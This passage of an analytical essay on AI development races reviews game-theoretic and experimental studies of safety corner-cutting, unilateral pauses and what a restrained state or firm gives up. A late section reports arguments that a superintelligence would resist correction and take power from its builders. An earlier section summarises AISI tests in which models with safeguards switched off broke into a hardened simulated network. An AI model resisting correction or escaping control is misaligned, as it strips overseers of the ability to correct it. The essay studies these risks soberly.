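A leader's exit lengthens the race in one sense, because the next developer has further to go, but probably not by enough to change rivals' spending on safety. In Han and colleagues' model, the prize is 10,000 and market income is 4 per round, so the two are equal over a race of 2,500 rounds. With 100 rounds left, the prize is worth 100 per round. If the exit added 20 rounds, the prize would still be worth about 83 per round, and rivals would still gain by cutting corners. To change that, the exit would have to convince them that the prize was much further away than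 they had thought.

No developer starts ahead in Han and colleagues' model, so it has no leader who could leave. Its setbacks fall on the developers themselves. Han and colleagues report that sharing a setback among the developers does not change the results for short races, but they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. Their advice to encourage risk-taking in some long races therefore does not apply to disasters that would kill or injure other people.

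Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put always-safe and always-unsafe developers into networks. Unsafe behaviour became much less common where a few developers had many more competitors than the rest, but barely changed on a grid where everyone had the same number. The frontier looks more like the uneven network, because the top few companies compete with nearly everyone. If one of them is setting a safe example that others follow, its exit could do more damage than a count of developers would suggest.

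### An experiment on falling behind

These results all depend on assumptions about how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to play a simulated AI race and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the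 end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe in 56% of decisions in both the 60% and 90% groups, and in 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

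The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people responded to their opponent. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, enough to turn an even chance into about 70%. In fuller versions of the analysis, the odds after an opponent's Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe. The effect was weaker in the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that model, the odds rose by about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

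The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for what each player had done in the first round, and not significant (p = 0.113) without that adjustment. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, each step of lead instead raised the estimated odds by nearly a fifth.

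If the pattern is real and team A leaves, B is no longer behind and should cut fewer corners, unless it has already got into the habit. C is still behind, but the leader is now closer, so C has more reason to think that a gamble could put it in front. The stronger finding, that players copy unsafe behaviour, suggests that B's choices will then depend heavily on C's. If A was the careful one, its exit leaves B facing only a competitor that may be cutting corners, which would raise k.

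The experiment isn't a reliable basis for estimating the size of these effects. The players were individuals risking a few pounds over about 20 minutes. They could see their opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, whereas an AI company can't directly observe how much safety work a rival has skipped. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment also didn't test how people respond when a leader leaves, because each race had only two players and ended if one dropped out.

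## Models of when pausing alone pays

A leader's exit may make its rivals more careful, but it may not be in the leader's own interest. Three models from 2026 address whether a developer benefits from slowing down or pausing while others carry on. In all three, the developer keeps the capability it has built and can go on competing, which may not be true of one that has moved permanently to specialised systems.

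### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it stays constant during a pause, and the firm can resume at any time. A safety threshold, which represents things like alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

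There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) never falls as that firm moves further above the threshold, and the trailing firm adds nothing to it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, and both firms discount future profits at rate r.

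Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, their speeds depend on their positions. Two tied firms race up to the threshold and then move along with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader either pauses to let that happen, perhaps after racing a little further, or races forever if that leaves it better off.

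The simplest case has a constant hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms are tied exactly on it. In multiples of its current profit rate, each firm can expect

1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is therefore at least as good for both when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.2. Both firms' profits grow at a rate of 0.4 with racing and 0.2 with pacing, so pacing lowers growth by 0.2 and is worth it if the hazard is at least 0.2.

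The firms may not pace even when both would gain from it. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same cutoff of 0.2, because a firm that speeds up only sets off a race. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − g)α, which is 0.5 here. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profits, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

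If the hazard is below 0.2, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.2 and 0.5, both would prefer to pace but may be stuck in a race. Above 0.5, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, but only until the rival catches up and takes over the frontier. If the hazard varies with distance, the same cutoffs apply to a kind of average, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, and raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve them.

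In the middle range, a leader can risk little by slowing down temporarily. In one example from the paper, with different profit rates and a hazard that rises with distance, a leader on the threshold is slightly ahead of its rival. Racing at once gives it a payoff of 0.3448. If it slows down until the rival draws level and the rival keeps racing, its payoff is 0.3396, a loss of 1.5%. If the rival starts pacing once level, the leader's payoff is about 0.370 and the danger disappears. Slowing down is worthwhile if the leader sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will cooperate.

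The leader risks little on this bet because it can go back to racing. If it stopped for good while the rival raced on, the leader would get at most 0.25, even if no disaster happened.

### What the option to pause guarantees

The option to pause alone also limits how dangerous any equilibrium can be. Suppose one firm pauses briefly. Its rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so the rival has its own reason to wait for the threshold and won't accept a lower payoff than waiting would give it. The rival can only get that much if both firms have a good chance of surviving, so the firm that paused can count on at least a certain fraction of its rival's payoff.

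If a firm can get more by pausing than by racing, its guaranteed minimum payoff is higher. The same minimum applies whenever the firms are tied on the threshold again, which makes an earlier pause more valuable and raises the minimum further. Repeating the argument raises the minimum to a limit. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that the firms' average payoff falls below this limit, so there is a maximum probability of disaster by any given date.

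The bound has demanding conditions. The firms must start tied on the threshold, safety must advance at more than half of full speed, and r must be larger than α. The firm that pauses must also be able to rejoin the race, so the bound doesn't cover a firm that leaves for good.

### If one of the two firms leaves

A permanent exit also changes the remaining firm's incentives. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that speeds up provokes its rival to race. Once the rival has left, the remaining firm keeps the whole gain from its own progress, and it will pace only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)α. The minimum hazard at which it will pace therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.5. At a hazard of 0.3, two firms could both pace without any risk, but if one left, the other would race forever.

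Using the model's formulas with a discount rate of 1.2, a firm that starts level with its rival on the threshold gets these payoffs:

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Firm stops for good | Rival's best reply to the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.53 | Race |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.48 | Race |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Pace |

Stopping for good beats racing only in the last row, where the danger is great enough that the remaining firm holds back on its own. In the other rows, a firm that stops loses about half its payoff and the risk stays as high as in a race, because its rival was level with it and advances the frontier just as fast.

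These figures also make a narrow-only policy look better than it is, because they assume the firm keeps selling its old general models. If it replaced them with a specialised business with steady profits, that business would have to earn about 36% more than the general models were earning on the day of the exit to match the payoff from racing, at a hazard of 0.3. This assumes that a disaster would end the specialised profits too.

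### Hidden progress

Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. In another version of the model, a new system becomes visible and starts to earn money and create risk only after a fixed lag L. A firm can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). If both firms then race, the rival can never close the gap, because neither can exceed full speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive.

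With the same numbers as in the table, pacing is impossible at any lag if the hazard is below 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, it is possible only if the lag is at most about 0.39, where 1 is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At 0.4, the limit is about 1.02. From 0.5 upwards, pacing is possible with any lag, although racing remains an equilibrium too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow their internal work. That would help two firms that can both still race, but a firm that has left the race could only learn of its rival's secret progress, not threaten to match it.

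### When stopping is irreversible

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, tests permanent exit more directly. In its model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Fudenberg and Koh argue that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost so much that an exit is final in practice. A firm that has stopped still earns money from its existing technology, but less as its rival advances. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it continues until both firms have stopped.

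In the main numerical example, racing forever is worth 1.18 times current profits to each firm. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74, or 37% less. If both stop immediately, each gets 10, because their profits continue without any risk.

The benefit of stopping together is so large that a firm should be willing to stop first even if its rival is slow to notice, provided the rival would then follow. Stopping first is worthwhile for average delays of up to 15 units of time, even though a continuing race would bring disaster after one unit on average. At the 15-unit limit, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster.

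The rival doesn't need goodwill to follow. In the example, the hazard is 1 and the gain from a firm's own progress is 0.5, so a firm alone at the frontier prefers to stop. The same reasoning extends to more than two firms if every firm sees the others' decisions at once.

Doubt about the rival makes a large difference. Suppose each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. With an average delay of 2, the example's formulas give these results:

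- If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, both firms might stop at once or both might race forever.
- Above 17%, stopping first pays against a rival that would otherwise race until it noticed. At 50%, two rational firms have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever.

Faster detection can make matters worse, because a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If the chance that the rival is rational is 10%, cutting the average delay from 2 to 1.25 eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.83.

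This is the best case for lasting one-sided restraint in any of these models, since leaving can benefit the firm even though it can never come back. But it only works if the rival already finds further progress more dangerous than profitable. A rival that sees little danger would take the lead, and a faster or clearer announcement wouldn't change that.

### A moratorium between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) applies a simpler game to states deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence. A front-runner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing gives a safety level of 0.85, so a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Pausing gives complete safety but slows the state down.

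The front-runner's capability advantage is Δ, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is about 73% when Δ and σ are both 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the front-runner alone pauses, its advantage shrinks to 0.35 and its chance of winning falls to 67%.

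A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, whoever causes it. If the state's own safety level is s and its rival's is t, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C].

Take C = 1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. If both states race and the winner's advantage is small (W = 0.2), the front-runner expects 0.73 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.53, or 0.65. If it pauses alone, it expects 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.53, or 0.84. The table adds a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) and two versions of a permanent exit, in which the front-runner's chance of winning is zero:

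| Front-runner's situation | Payoff, W = 0.2 | Payoff, W = 1 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states race | 0.65 | 0.47 | 15% |
| It pauses alone | 0.84 | 0.62 | 5% |
| It leaves, and the laggard races on | 0.53 | −0.15 | 15% |
| It leaves, and the laggard becomes fully safe | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0% |

The front-runner is better off pausing alone for either prize, because doing so lowers its chance of winning by six or seven percentage points but makes its victory safe. This is closer to slow, careful development than to what most people would call a pause, since the state that pauses still builds superintelligence first two times out of three.

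For any W above zero, a front-runner that leaves while the laggard keeps racing does worse than if it had stayed in the race, losing 0.85 × 0.73 × W. The harm from a catastrophe, C, gives it no reason to leave, however large C is, because the chance of a catastrophe stays at 15%.

The last row is more favourable to leaving because, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard left without a competitor can choose complete safety. Leaving then beats racing if W is below about 0.39. One could reasonably hope for such safety if there were only two contenders and the laggard took the danger seriously.

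A more predictable race makes pausing much less attractive. If Δ and σ are both 0.1, pausing alone cuts the front-runner's chance of winning from 73% to 38%. When the winner takes all, the outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be:

- If C is below about 2.8, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption.
- Between 2.8 and 4.3, each state would pause if the other did, but neither would do so alone. This is Trust.
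- Above 4.3, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause as well. This is Safe Harmony.

In a fourth outcome, Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This happens when the race is uncertain and a catastrophe would do little harm. With the earlier values of 0.5 and W = 1, it occurs when C is below about 0.26.

Within the game, pausing can be in a state's own interest, but the model makes pausing look easier than it is. Each state moves only once, so a state that is behind can't use a rival's long pause to build up a lead. The race also ends with the first superintelligence, though in reality the loser might still build its own. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

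### How much of the race comes from rivalry

A developer's reasons for racing also matter, because its exit removes only some of them for everyone else. Gan measures the incentive to race by a hurdle. This is the amount by which one more month of delay must cut the cumulative hazard of catastrophe before a lab will accept the delay. For three racing labs, it is 8.3% a month and has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, since labs prefer earlier profits.
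- 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, in which each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%.

A rule that bound all three labs would leave only the 0.25, because one of them wins the prize no matter how slowly they all go. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce the 50% research share assumed for three racing labs, so the 7.5 shows how strong rivalry would have to be to explain such a fast race, rather than measuring how strong it is.

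Gan also divides the reduction in risk between two causes, rivalry and labs' failure to count all the hazard they create. The common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% and stretch the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. Removing the contest alone would lower the risk to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If labs first had to count all the hazard they create, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65%. If racing carried a 25% risk rather than 75%, the three shares would be 69%, 20% and 44%. Rivalry is a large part of the problem in every version, but its exact share depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet.

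One lab's restraint removes neither cause for the others. Suppose one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of its computation, the level a common rule would set. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve, but it is still a lot for a single company to bring about.

If one lab restricts itself to narrow AI while its rivals pursue general AI, its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%, while everyone's chance of survival rises from 25% to 43%. Under Gan's payoff formula, the lab ends up about a fifth worse off than if it had raced. To choose restraint voluntarily, it would need to care about people outside the company or about losses the formula leaves out.

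When one lab slows down a little, its rivals may speed up. Each rival now has better odds of winning, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down. But its odds also respond more to extra speed, which encourages it to go faster. With three labs, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is worth more than three times the business a lab keeps without it. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times as much. Below those levels, the rivals speed up.

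A lab that spends 0.06% of its computation on research has almost left the race, so a complete exit would probably reduce risk by a similar amount. The lab could lose much more by exiting, because Gan's restrained lab keeps the rest of its general-AI business and a small chance of the prize. The remaining labs would still compete with each other, and might do so even if they all believed the technology was a bad bet. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a large enough market race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

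## What a restrained state gives up

A company that gives up general AI mainly loses profit. A state also risks slower economic growth, weaker armed forces, less secure computer networks and less influence over international rules. How much it loses depends on how quickly rivals move ahead and whether it could catch up if it reversed its decision.

### How quickly a gap opens

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. If the trend holds, a state whose models do not improve for a year will end it with a time horizon about a tenth as long as that of a rival that started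 level. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, or just over three working days. A rival starting from that level would reach about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, after a year.

Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to seven months, so the United States would spend the first part of a standstill losing its lead. After a year it would be five to nine months behind, and its models' time horizon would be shorter than that of Chinese models by a factor of 2.6 to 5.7. The gap would be smaller if Chinese companies depend on distilling newer American models.

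A state would give up more under a lasting narrow-only policy than under a one-year halt. The gap would reach a factor of 100 after two years. Under a strict version of the policy, the state would also stop using the general models it already had.

The factor of ten is fairly robust as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That puts the one-year gap between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affected both countries' models equally would not change the ratio between them. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could distort the doubling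 time and might matter more than these errors.

The practical meaning of a tenfold gap is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's leading models are well past 30 minutes, so another tenfold increase would probably reflect a large difference in ability, at least in software.

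### Computer security

A smooth trend can hide sudden jumps in particular skills. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports such a jump in hacking. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to compromise it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

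The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. But the older model failed completely at a task its successors completed every time.

If a state had stopped at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, its security teams could test a network like this one with their best model, see every attack fail and conclude that the network was safe, even though a rival's newer model could break in for a few hundred dollars.

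The state could train a specialised system to find security flaws in software, but the system might not be very good at it. Moonshot's Kimi model kept most of its hacking skill after the company removed security material from its training, which suggests that much of the skill comes from general programming ability. A system with that much programming ability would be hard to call narrow.

Downloading someone else's open-weight model would help, if the policy allowed it, but such models are six or seven months behind on hacking skills, which is a long time in this field. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's small, weakly defended test network. About seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy.

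### Economic growth

RAND, an American research organisation, has published an estimate of what an economy loses by keeping AI as a tool. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, modelled two versions of the same economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people, and adds between 10% and 90% to a human researcher's output. In Agent World, AI systems can do jobs and research on their own, and their number grows with the supply of computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities, and got these results:

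| Economy | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but some runs with explosive growth raise that average considerably. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 65% larger after 20 years, which is still a very large gap between two countries that started out equal. Tool World does better in about 2% of runs, because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

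Sytsma's assumptions produce much of the gap. Only people can do research independently in Tool World, and their number grows slowly. Agent World's systems are safe by assumption, and the model sets no explicit limit on their electricity use.

The model also compares two separate worlds, whereas a restrained state would share one with its rivals. It could buy their products and copy their inventions, which would narrow the gap. But its industries would also compete with theirs, and investors might prefer their faster-growing economies, which could widen the gap.

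### Military strength and intelligence

The most serious military fear is that a rival's general AI could make nuclear deterrence fail. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) contrasts these worries with the view of political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. If Fearon is right, a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can safely fall much further behind than one without.

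A widening gap could be dangerous even if the rival never meant to use its advantage. States have gone to war before to stop a rival from becoming too strong, and the restrained state would be the one falling behind. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the risk would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

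Staying in the race has military dangers too. It encourages both sides to automate warfare, which leaves less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might believe it would win. A state that drops out gives its rival less reason to fear it, which may be worth something even if the rival stays in the race.

In intelligence work, a restrained state would mainly lose the ability to use AI for broader tasks. Specialised systems can translate intercepted messages and find vehicles in satellite images. Combining those results with financial records, news reports and an agency's own files takes more general ability, as does breaking into foreign networks. The Zero Energy results suggest that one generation of models can be decisive in such break-ins.

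### Influence over international rules

A state that has already stopped pursuing general AI has less to bargain with. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and use its strong position to create an international safety regime. A state that isn't developing general AI can't offer to slow down if a rival does the same. It can offer not to resume, but that offer is worth something only if the rival believes it could.

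Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. It depends on China not starting a war to prevent American superintelligence, and on the United States then being able to pressure or disarm China without unacceptable harm. It also depends on the American government treating safety as an important goal, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. A restrained state may therefore give up less influence than supporters of racing suppose.

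A restrained state would also keep some influence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want Soviet weapons to go off by accident. Rendall and colleagues expect countries to share and adopt ways of controlling AI for the same reason. A government can also gain expertise by testing other people's models, as AISI did with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the government needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer has less reason to cooperate with a country that buys nothing from it.

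### Whether a lead could become permanent

All these losses would matter less if a restrained state could recover them later. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader could instead get so far ahead economically that nobody ever caught up. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so a larger economy would grow faster. In the simplest version, with no trade and no copying, output follows

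Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so it rises as the economy grows. Suppose country A starts out twice as large as country B. By the time A has doubled in size, it is three times as large as B. By the time A has grown tenfold, it is 11 times as large.

Through trade, the rest of the world could act as one large economy, so if everyone has the same AI, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

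Copying is a bigger obstacle. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for long periods of the 20th century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. To prevent copying, a leader would have to stop its companies from selling AI services and machines abroad, even though the sales would make it richer. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, so much of the new technology would probably be built there. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United States or China could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force.

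The half-of-world-output condition applies when all countries have the technology that makes growth accelerate, so it would not protect a state that had given up general AI. That state would keep growing at an ordinary rate, and a rival could outgrow it from a starting share much smaller than half.

How soon this happened would depend on how fast general AI made the rival grow. At Sytsma's average rates, an Agent World country would take 63 years to become ten times as large as a Tool World country that started at the same size, so a restrained state would have decades to reconsider. If the rival's output doubled every year, it would take less than three and a half years, which would leave hardly any time to reconsider.

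In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma also directly models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, which differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which yields data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, these effects sometimes turned a modest lead into extreme dominance, even without AI that rapidly improved itself. In others, copying and slow investment let the follower catch up.

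A follower that acted while the gap was small gained much more for its effort than one that waited. Acting could delay or prevent dominance that came from use and investment, but did little once AI was rapidly improving itself. A state that plans to stay out of general AI until it sees clear evidence of falling behind might therefore restart too late to prevent a rival's dominance.

It remains unclear whether AI will improve itself that quickly. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis, revised his views in *Updates from METR report* (2026), after METR reported on AI's growing role in research. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, and says AI has already about doubled the pace of progress. He became only moderately more inclined to expect an explosive feedback loop, which he calls "far from inevitable", because a shortage of computing power for experiments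 could still slow progress.

### Whether the builder would hold the power

Both of Sytsma's models assume that AI stays under its owners' control. Aguirre rejects that assumption for the most powerful systems, which he expects to take power from whoever builds them. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that people could not follow decisions made far faster than they can think, and that a system pursuing its own goals would have reason to resist correction. The country that built it would then gain nothing. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that if the system escapes control, "AI itself wins the race".

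This argument reduces what a state gives up by leaving the race, but the size of the reduction depends on the chance of losing control. If that chance is 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, the state gives up a prize worth 85% of what it would be if control were certain. If the chance is 80%, the prize is worth only 20% of its value under certain control. The argument therefore removes most of the sacrifice only for someone who thinks loss of control is likely, not just possible. It also doesn't cover general models short of superintelligence, whose advantages a restrained state would lose first.

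Even an obedient superintelligence might not benefit the country that built it. Forethought describes how a small group could use obedient AI to seize the government, and Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. The value of winning for ordinary citizens therefore also depends on who would control the system.

### Different races

Some analysts think the United States and China have different goals in AI. On this view, American companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, while China's government cares more about using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, promotes adoption in industry and public services.

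Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They would expect a race like the one for nuclear weapons to bring more secrecy and tighter controls on technology than China or the United States has, and the United States has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip exports. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

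If this is right, the United States could slow down with less fear that China would take a decisive lead. But whatever the government's aims, Chinese companies are plainly building general AI, and they are not far behind. China's priorities could also change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race might push China to join one.

The emphasis on applications offers only limited support for narrow-only restraint. It suggests that a country can prosper with general models a few months behind the best, as long as its companies use them well. A country with no general AI would also miss many of those uses. In Sytsma's model of two economies, wide use is one factor that can turn a small lead into a large one.

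A state that built only narrow AI would still keep part of its strength. Rendall and colleagues observe that research on AI and war has overwhelmingly focused on narrow AI, so the state would keep most of the military uses that scholars have studied. It could build systems to guide drones, intercept missiles or run factory robots, since these do not need unrelated abilities such as writing essays or answering legal questions.

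AI adds only about a twentieth as much growth in Sytsma's Tool World as in Agent World. That probably understates what narrow systems can do, because Sytsma assumes that tools do not replace workers, whereas a narrow-only policy would allow self-driving lorries and fully automatic factories. The harder problem for the restrained state is that its rivals can also build specialised systems, and can use general AI to help design them.

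## Whether firms with only specialised AI can survive

A company that stops developing general AI has to earn its revenue from specialised products, while its rivals' general models keep getting better at the same tasks. It can survive if it sells something a general model can't easily supply. A better model for one task is rarely enough, because that advantage tends to be temporary.

### How general models take over a specialised market

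When a general model first matches a specialised product's quality, it usually costs much more, but its price then falls. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

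Suppose a specialised system costs a tenth as much as a general model of equal quality. If the specialist's costs stay the same and the general model's fall 13-fold a year, the advantage disappears in about 11 months. Even a hundredfold advantage lasts less than two years. The specialist can cut its costs too, so its advantage may last longer. The general model's costs also fall more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a tenfold advantage lasts about 18 months.

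Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year, on a set of competition mathematics problems, to a thousandfold. Test prices leave out the cost of checking an answer before anyone relies on it, and that cost probably falls more slowly.

Breadth gives general models another advantage. An office that already pays for a general model to write letters and analyse data can try it on a new task for little more than the cost of running it. A specialised supplier has to persuade the same office to sign another contract, carry out another security review and train its staff on another product. Its system therefore has to be noticeably better or cheaper than the general model.

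Firms with only specialised AI would also compete with free models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, and would have to keep improving its models or offer better services around them.

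### What happened in finance and medicine

In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data, trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text came from finance. Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with general models later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a test of conversational questions that require calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT answered 43% correctly and GPT-4 answered 76%, although OpenAI had not built GPT-4 for finance. Bloomberg could withstand this result because customers pay mainly for its data, but a company that sold only the model would have been in serious trouble.

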